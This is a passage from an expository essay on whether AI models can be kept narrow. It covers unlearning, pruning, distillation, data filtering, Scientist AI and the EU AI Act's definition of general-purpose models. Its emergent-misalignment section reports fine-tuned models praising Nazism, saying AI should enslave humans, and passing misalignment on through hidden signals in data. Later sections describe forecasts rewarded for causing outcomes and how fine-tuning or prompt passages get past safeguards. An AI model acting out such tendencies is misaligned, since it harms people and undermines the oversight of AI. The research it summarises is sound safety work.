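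Brief retraining is a stronger test, provided that it doesn't teach the ability again. With arbitrary facts, researchers can prevent this by testing the model on facts it couldn't infer from the retraining examples. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied this test to unlearning methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Fine-tuning on some of the supposedly removed facts recovered 88% of the model's earlier accuracy on others, so the methods had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that models still recover such knowledge quickly and that researchers poorly understand why.

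Skills are harder to test this way because practice on one set of long divisions improves performance on others. Researchers need to compare the fine-tuned model with a similar model that never had the skill. If the fine-tuned model needs 100 examples to regain long division and the other model needs 100,000 to learn it, the fine-tuned model had kept most of what the skill requires. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes spurious from true forgetting by how much retraining is needed to reverse it. It reports that spurious forgetting often takes only 50 to 100 examples to reverse, while true forgetting takes extensive retraining on full datasets.

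By this standard, a model trained only on chess transcripts lacks the ability to write poetry. A general model fine-tuned to translate may write no poetry in normal use, yet need only a few examples to do so. Many abilities will fall between these cases, since a model can keep some components of a skill and lose others.

### Cutting a model down for one subject

Compression might remove abilities more reliably because it deletes part of the network. It is also the easiest way to test Drexler's argument that cost pressure removes unused abilities. *TrimLLM* (2024) specialized LLaMA-7B, an early Meta language model, for one test at a time by fine-tuning it and dropping whole layers until 40% of its parameters remained. The table gives the model's scores before and after specialization. The last column gives the range of scores for the four models specialized for other tests.

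| Test | Original model | Specialized for this test | Specialized for another test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.4 | 77.6 | 54.9–62.4 |
| SciQ (science) | 89.7 | 91.2 | 72.5–81.1 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 22.4 | 47.5 | 9.1–18.9 |
| LexGLUE (law) | 32.1 | 39.5 | 12.4–21.7 |
| FinanceQA (finance) | 33.6 | 41.3 | 14.8–18.3 |

Every specialized model beat the original on its own test and did worse than the original on all the others, which fits Drexler's prediction. But the size of the losses varied a lot. On PIQA, where questions have two options, some of the models scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. On SciQ, which has four options, they all stayed far above the 25% guessing rate. Most of the MedMCQA scores are below the guessing rate, which suggests that the models often failed to give a usable answer, whatever they knew about medicine. Fine-tuning may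 also have hidden some abilities that the layer dropping had left intact, and the comparison can't distinguish these from abilities that the layer dropping removed.

Pruning works differently in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A developer can run the model on text from one subject, see which experts the router uses, and delete the others. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) applied this method to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The model scored 70.1 on science questions and 75.9 on medical ones after pruning for science, but 46.9 and 46.4 after pruning for mathematics. Pruning for one subject seems to preserve performance on related subjects, as one would expect if they share experts.

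Other evidence, however, suggests that compressing a model for one domain doesn't have to make it much worse at others. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) tuned its compression to one domain at a time and found that Llama 3.1 8B still had an average of 92.6% relative accuracy on general tasks. General-purpose compression did about as well on those tasks. The effect probably depends on how much a developer removes and how they choose what to remove.

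Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, tried the method on translation, Drexler's example. From GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, they kept the experts that the router used most during translation. They measured translation quality with an automatic score from 0 to 1. Where they retrained the pruned model, they used 10,000 translations generated by the original model.

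| Experts removed | Parameters | Retraining | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 billion | None | 0.942 |
| 50% | 11.3 billion | None | 0.930 |
| 69% | 7.8 billion | None | 0.859 |
| 69% | 7.8 billion | 10,000 examples | 0.904 |
| 75% | 6.6 billion | 10,000 examples | 0.902 |
| 87.5% | 4.2 billion | 10,000 examples | 0.871 |

Translation evidently needs only part of a general model, so keeping unused abilities can waste resources, in this case mostly memory. The pruned model still uses four experts per layer for each token, so it does about as much computation as before.

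Before retraining, the model with 87.5% of its experts removed failed on every input. Retraining on 10,000 examples is unlikely to have taught it translation from scratch, so the failure probably came from damage to basic functions such as formatting an answer and stopping at the right point. Martin and colleagues also suggest that pruning often disrupts how the model carries out the task more than its ability to translate. They tested only translation, so the experiment doesn't show which other abilities the small models kept.

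A developer can also train a new model on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. The new model may not learn abilities that the larger model has but doesn't show. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that distillation discarded such latent abilities while preserving the desired behaviour. Drexler had suggested extracting compact systems from a general one, and this is some of the best evidence that doing so can exclude unwanted abilities. However, distillation requires training another model, and fine-tuning or prompting the original doesn't have the same effect.

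### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues extended a finding they first published in 2025 in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests.

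Betley and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. They call this effect emergent misalignment. They selected the questions themselves, and another copy of GPT-4o judged the answers, so the percentages don't measure how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use.

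Several controls help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. The flawed code alone is therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

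Betley and colleagues also found the effect with numbers. They had a model continue number sequences after telling it to be "evil and misaligned", then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers without that instruction. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions resembled the training examples in format. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code. A narrow training set can therefore affect a wide range of answers and still have its strongest effect on inputs that resemble its examples.

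The leading explanation is that a language model uses some of the same internal features for many kinds of harmful behaviour. Training it to write insecure code strengthens those features, which then affect its other answers. Studies that Betley and colleagues review support this. One found a "toxic persona" feature that becomes stronger with training on tasks such as writing insecure code and is then active on questions unrelated to coding. Others raised or lowered misalignment by adding or subtracting particular patterns in the model's activity.

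*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training that a chat model received earlier. One experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model with no chat or safety training, and found that it gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. This evidence is limited because the model responded to every question with code. The researchers had to place each question inside a program, where it is hard to distinguish a misaligned answer from more insecure code.

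Both explanations depend on what the model learned before the fine-tuning. A model trained only on short programs could not have praised Nazi ideology, because it would never have learned about it. A narrow change can spread to many subjects because pretraining covered them. The change is also fairly easy to reverse. In one study that Betley and colleagues discuss, training on a small number of harmless examples reduced it, even when the examples came from a different subject.

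Distillation does not reliably stop such tendencies. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. This doesn't contradict the evidence that distillation discards latent abilities, because a tendency to behave badly is not an ability. But it means inspecting the training examples may not reveal everything a new model will learn from them.

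### Training by reward on checkable problems

Developers now often add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. The model writes an answer y to a problem x, and the program returns a reward r(x, y), usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training tries to raise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the problem set and y from the model's own answers.

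This differs from pretraining in both its loss and its data. Log loss scores every token against an existing text, whereas this objective gives full reward to any answer that passes the check. The problems cover far fewer subjects than web text. If the model never produces a correct answer, training has no successes to reinforce, so this stage depends heavily on abilities the model already has.

Even so, the gains often extend beyond the training problems. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on algorithmic puzzles improved by 29.1% on algebra and 22.3% on geometry, though this training included no problems from either category. Training on games improved algebra performance by 21.8%, but the model remained poor at the games themselves.

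*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on problems from other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and questions about tables unless they trained on problems of the same kind. The paper attributes this difference to pretraining, which covers the first group much better than the second. Training on other subjects also helped less on harder mathematics and code tests than on easier ones. This suggests that much of the transfer draws out abilities the model already had.

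Part of the improvement comes from formatting answers correctly rather than from better reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 standard problems. The original model scored 13%, largely because it didn't put its answers in the form that the scoring program expected. Imitating worked examples raised the score to 55%, and reward training raised it to 65%. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would greatly overestimate how much mathematics the model had learned.

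These studies mostly measure transfer from one kind of reasoning problem to another. They give good reason to doubt that narrow reward training confines a model to its training problems, but they don't show what happens to abilities such as writing fiction or translating Icelandic.

### What finished products reveal about pretraining

A current chatbot has been through several stages of training, so its successes, such as the one on the cube puzzle, can't show what next-token prediction achieves alone. A pretrained model's failures, such as the 13% score on MATH-500, are also unreliable evidence, because the model may know the answer but present it in the wrong form.

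Researchers can get better evidence by testing the same model before and after each training stage, with enough examples in the prompt to make the required format clear. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the problems, they also need to vary both. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) does this by combining different kinds of prompt with different kinds of reward while keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. Outsiders can seldom run such tests on commercial products because companies often release only the finished model.

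## Can an AI system be kept bounded by limiting its training data or its objective?

Fine-tuning and prompting leave many of a general model's abilities in place, so a developer who wants a bounded system has reason to set the bounds before training. One way is to restrict the training distribution, D, so that the model never learns certain things. Another is to keep D broad but choose an objective that never rewards the model for acting on the world.

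### Knowledge metering

Drexler worked out a plan for restricting data four years before his report on AI services. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes a difficult starting point: AI systems can already design better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and companies will use them anyway. He proposes to separate the ability to learn from what a system knows, and then to control what each system learns. He calls this control "knowledge metering". The whole plan has four steps:

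1. Developers have an existing AI system build the smallest system that can still learn well. They measure size by minimum description length (MDL), roughly the length of the shortest full description of the system. They test the small system only after teaching it, so it needs the ability to learn the material but doesn't have to contain it.
2. They make copies of the small system and teach each one a single specialty, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft, from a curriculum they have audited.
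3. They can then compress each specialist again, which narrows its knowledge to what the specialty requires and can remove its ability to learn more.
4. They return each specialist to the same saved state after every task, so that it doesn't accumulate information from the tasks.

The first step should remove vocabulary, for example, because a dictionary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. Drexler points out that infants can learn any language without starting with the words of one. Once the words are gone, a system can't recover them by reasoning, so it couldn't produce a dictionary of Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. It also couldn't work out history, most of biology, or the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Mathematics and logic can be worked out by reasoning, and Drexler expects the small system to retain knowledge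 of that kind.

Metering therefore depends on what a system can infer from the material it is allowed to see. Entropy gives a way to express this. Let F be a fact that the developer wants to keep out and K the permitted curriculum. The curriculum reveals

I(F; K) = H(F) − H(F|K)

bits about F, where H(F) is the uncertainty about F without the curriculum and H(F|K) is the uncertainty that remains with it. If F is the Chicomuceltec word for "river" and K is a physics course, the two terms are equal and the course reveals nothing. If F is the smaller prime factor of 8633, any course in arithmetic reveals it completely, even if the number 89 never appears in the course.

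Most real cases fall between these two, and nobody can calculate I(F; K) for them. Drexler acknowledges that although the limits of inference will sometimes be clear, for informal knowledge of the world, how much a system could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". The tasks also carry information. A specialist that receives a long series of requests for bridge designs could learn something about rivers, traffic and budgets, which is why Drexler wants to reset it after each task.

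He also warns that safe specialists might not remain safe when combined. His main example is an engineering system in which one component talks to the user, another turns the request into a physical specification, and others generate designs, test them and store the good ones. No component needs broad knowledge of the world. But he concedes that people could combine such parts into systems with "effectively unconstrained" capabilities, and that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum of reasoning from ends to means.

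In 2015 Drexler could say that machine learning already kept learning separate from knowledge, since a compact program could learn from gigabytes of data. Language models have made the separation harder. A network with random parameters contains no knowledge, but it also can't learn a subject from a textbook or from a few examples in a prompt. It acquires much of that ability during pretraining, along with knowledge from the corpus. Researchers who want a capable model without some dangerous knowledge have therefore mostly started with broad text and removed the dangerous subject, which is the opposite of Drexler's approach.

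### Removing a subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to protect open-weight models, where safeguards added after pretraining are easy to undo because anyone can download and retrain the model.

They had a language model compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The stricter version of their filter deleted every training document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, including some on harmless biology. The milder version differed only in the final stage, which was shorter than the main one. In that stage, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored about half of them. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens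 of text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested for missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Guessing at random among its four options gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

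On this second version, the filtered models scored at chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but filtering was less effective there than circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall decline on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. One limitation is that the unfiltered model had learned little, because the researchers stopped training it once it reached about 50% on the original test.

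A document filter has to keep or delete each text as a whole. GPT-2 learned French partly from phrases inside English web pages, so such a filter could remove those phrases only by deleting the English around them. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, which is closely related. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

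A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the text on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford then tried two treatments. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but its predictions of them don't count:

L = −Σ mᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), with mᵢ = 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others.

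Masking leaves the text intact, so strictly speaking it changes the loss rather than the data. In practice it works much like a data filter, because it gives medical predictions no weight in the average. But unlike a model trained with medical words removed, a masked model can still use those words as context for predicting other words, and may learn something about them in the process.

Rathi and Radford measured the damage by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, this was less than a 7,000th of the computation actually used with token removal, and about a 30th with document filtering. In their series of models, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By my calculation, the 1.8-billion-parameter model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model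 with 20 million parameters after token removal, and about as well as one with 330 million after document filtering. The smallest model in the series has more than 20 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably relies on extending the trend beyond the data, though the gap between the two methods is too large for that to matter much.

The largest models also scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. A language model acting as judge rated the token-filtered models' written answers to common health questions far less correct than the baseline's. One answer, for example, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The paper puts the drop in correctness at tenfold in one place and at up to twentyfold in another.

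Both studies also tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, as it does with most unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one treated with a leading unlearning method.

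This is good evidence that the filtered models lack most of the knowledge and aren't merely failing to show it, but the knowledge may still be recoverable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They think collecting good material may be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover.

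### When the prompt supplies what the training left out

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using the removed information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 new questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did poorly when the prompt contained only the question, but well when it also contained the abstract. They had still learned from the rest of the corpus how to read a passage and answer questions about it.

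Circuit breaking prevented this by making the models bad at using such passages, so the two methods work well together. But no combination tested withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may give little extra help, since a person who can search could read the passage without the model. That is reasonable when the answer is in one abstract, but less reassuring when a task involves combining hundreds of papers, which people increasingly want models to do. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, in experiments that stopped at 1.8 billion parameters. They caution that it could become less effective at larger scales, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a removed subject from a few examples in its prompt or from the few documents that the filter missed.

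The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could serve the same filtered model to all users and give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which developers removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works better when its target is precise. A fact about a virus comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. A model may also need some experience of harmful text to recognise it.

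Rathi and Radford's models could still recognise medicine, the subject filtered from their training data. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models simply learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

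These experiments support a narrower claim than the one Drexler made for metered specialists. A model trained without medical data is still a general model that can answer questions about physics or law as well as one trained on the full data. The developer has excluded only the subjects that somebody thought to list. To confine a system to one task, a developer has to choose which data to include, as with a model trained only on chess games or DNA. This is likely to make the system much worse at the task, as the translation results suggest, unless the task requires no knowledge of the wider world.

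Even a good list of subjects might miss relevant text. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier identifies tokens that express medical knowledge, which are not the same set as the tokens that improve medical ability, their real target. A passage on statistics, for example, could help a model to interpret clinical trials without mentioning medicine, which is an instance of Drexler's problem of inference.

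### An objective that doesn't reward action

The alternative is to let a system learn about everything but train it only to judge what is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part develops theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call the system "non-agentic" because it isn't supposed to have goals or carry out plans.

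A language model also outputs probabilities, but they are probabilities of text, so a popular mistake gets a high probability. Scientist AI should give the same mistake a probability close to zero, because its task is to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, not how often people make it. This objective is harder to train because a corpus contains what people wrote but doesn't reliably label what was true.

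Bengio and colleagues want to keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and that depositors react to the forecast. If it publishes 10%, they stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. If it publishes 99%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they have different average log losses:

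| Published probability of failure | Actual probability of failure | Average log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

If developers score a forecasting system on what happens after it publishes its forecasts, training favours a forecast that causes a bank to fail, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. This happens even though nobody gave the system a goal involving banks. If developers instead score it on a fixed record of past events, its forecasts can't change the outcomes, and this incentive disappears.

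Another of the paper's methods is to restrict the system to counterfactual queries, questions about what would happen under conditions that don't hold. The question about the bank could become "How likely would the bank be to fail if nobody saw this forecast?" The answer is then 10%, and predicting a panic would not make the forecast more accurate.

### Risks that remain with broad knowledge

The design addresses the danger that a highly capable system will pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Training never rewards Scientist AI for money, influence or staying switched on, so it gives the system no direct reason to seek them. If the design works, it also removes an incentive to deceive, because a false answer raises the loss.

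Limiting a system's objective does much less to prevent misuse than to prevent the system from acting on its own. Somebody who wants to make a dangerous substance would be greatly helped by a reliable estimate of which method is most likely to work, and a system with broad scientific knowledge could provide one whatever its objective. That knowledge comes from the training data, so to keep it from people who would misuse it, a developer would need to filter the data or restrict who can ask which questions. Filtering conflicts with the purpose of the system, since Bengio and colleagues want it to help with scientific research.

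A user can also build an agent out of an accurate predictor. Let s be the present situation, a an available action and G some goal. A short program can ask the predictor for P(G | s, a), the probability of reaching the goal after each action, and then choose

a* = the action a with the highest P(G | s, a).

The program carries out a*, observes the new situation and queries the predictor again. Each query is a factual question answered with a probability, but the combined system pursues G. The loop around a translation service has the same problem, but it is worse here because the predictor covers much more than translation. Although the objective limits what the developer trains the system to do, it can't limit what somebody does with the answers, so keeping the system bounded then depends on controlling access.

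Another objection is that to predict what companies, governments and criminals will do, a system has to represent plans and work out how they would unfold. It would then have much of the ability needed to plan, even if it never used that ability for itself. Bengio and colleagues don't treat the choice of objective as sufficient. They also describe strategies to keep the system non-agentic, which they say reduce the risk of agency emerging. As with factoring, a real network may have a property that the loss function would not reward at its minimum.

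Scientist AI would also have to compete commercially with agents, which can do a job rather than only advise on it. Some developers will build agents whatever the merits of the alternative. The proposal partly allows for this by suggesting that Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, estimating whether an agent's next action would cause harm. It also suggests using Scientist AI to help researchers build even more intelligent systems safely. The limits on Scientist AI don't automatically carry over to those systems, so their safety depends on what the researchers build.

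The case for Scientist AI is mostly an argument about incentives, whereas O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford trained models and measured what those models lacked. A comparable test of Scientist AI would train two systems on the same broad data, one to estimate whether claims are true and the other to complete tasks for reward. It would then measure how often each system pursued a goal that nobody had set, and how much extra software each needed to act as a capable agent. I expect Scientist AI to have a larger advantage on the first measure than on the second.

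### How EU law defines a general-purpose model

Legislators also have to decide what makes a model general, because the companies that provide such models have extra duties. Article 3(63) of the AI Act, as the European Commission quotes it in its guidelines, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition includes training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale" only as an example, introduced by the word "including".

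In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, as they do in next-token prediction, so the term covers most narrow losses of the kind discussed here. Under Article 3(63), a self-supervised loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to count as general-purpose. According to Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, the definition should likewise be based on the model's key functional characteristics.

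Recital 98 uses a looser test. It counts a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a very large dataset. The test considers the amount of training data but not its variety. Read literally, it would make Evo 2, the DNA model, general-purpose because Evo 2 meets both conditions, even though its knowledge is limited to genomes.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turn the recital into a test companies can apply. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose computation because this combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a billion parameters would reach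 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for generality and says its approach may change.

The draft set a lower threshold of 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. By the same rule of thumb, O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, so they would have met the draft threshold but fall short of the final one, even though they trained on broad web text. The Commission explains that the draft figure was based on smaller models from academic groups and non-profit organisations, which it didn't consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

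The restriction to certain outputs is also a proxy. The Commission reasons that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output supports such a wide range of abilities. But a model may produce language and do very little with it, so the guidelines add exceptions in both directions. A model that passes the test is not general-purpose if it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails the test is general-purpose if it can. Besides the speech transcriber described earlier, the Commission gives these examples of models outside the definition, each trained with 10²⁴ operations:

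| What the model is trained to do | Does it pass the initial test? |
|---|---|
| Generate speech from text | Yes |
| Increase the resolution of images | Yes |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes |
| Generate music from text that includes lyrics | Yes |
| Generate sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | Yes |
| Play chess or video games | No |
| Model weather or physical systems | No |

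In every case, the Commission bases the exclusion on the model being able to do only a narrow set of tasks competently. Some answers in the second column are debatable. The test mentions images generated from text, yet the Commission treats a model that only sharpens existing images as passing it. The chess answer is also debatable, because a very large model trained on chess transcripts would write its moves as text and so might pass the initial test. It would still be excluded for its narrow range, which suggests that the range of tasks mostly decides the hard cases.

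The parts of the law refer to different things:

| Provision | Training method | Data or computation | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(63) | Self-supervision, as an example | A large amount of data, as an example | Required |
| Recital 98 | Self-supervision | A large amount of data and at least a billion parameters | Inferred from the other two |
| Initial test in the guidelines | Not mentioned | More than 10²³ operations | Estimated from the type of output |
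| Exceptions in the guidelines | Not mentioned | Not decisive | Decisive |

None of them directly requires varied data, which the guidelines treat only as supporting evidence. This is sensible if the aim is to regulate what a model can do, because a model may learn more than expected from data that looks narrow, or fail to learn from data that looks broad. But somebody has to measure the range of tasks a model can do, and the Commission says it can't provide a precise list of tasks to check. A low score may also mean that an ability is hidden rather than lost.

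Under EU law, fine-tuning a general model for one service doesn't usually create a new general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and those duties cover only the modification. Fine-tuning a large model to translate would normally use far less, and the original provider remains responsible for the general model. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning often leaves a model's other abilities intact.

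The Act also has a stricter category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, where computation matters more. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can argue that the model still lacks capabilities on the level of the most advanced models, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold. According to the FAQ, the Commission will use fines to enforce the duties of general-purpose providers from 2 August 2026.

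A model with either of the technical limits discussed above could still meet the definition. A large language model without medical knowledge could perform a wide range of other tasks, so it would remain general-purpose. Scientist AI would probably be general-purpose too if a company sold it in Europe, because answering questions across all of science involves a wide range of tasks. The definition contains no exception for a model that only estimates probabilities.
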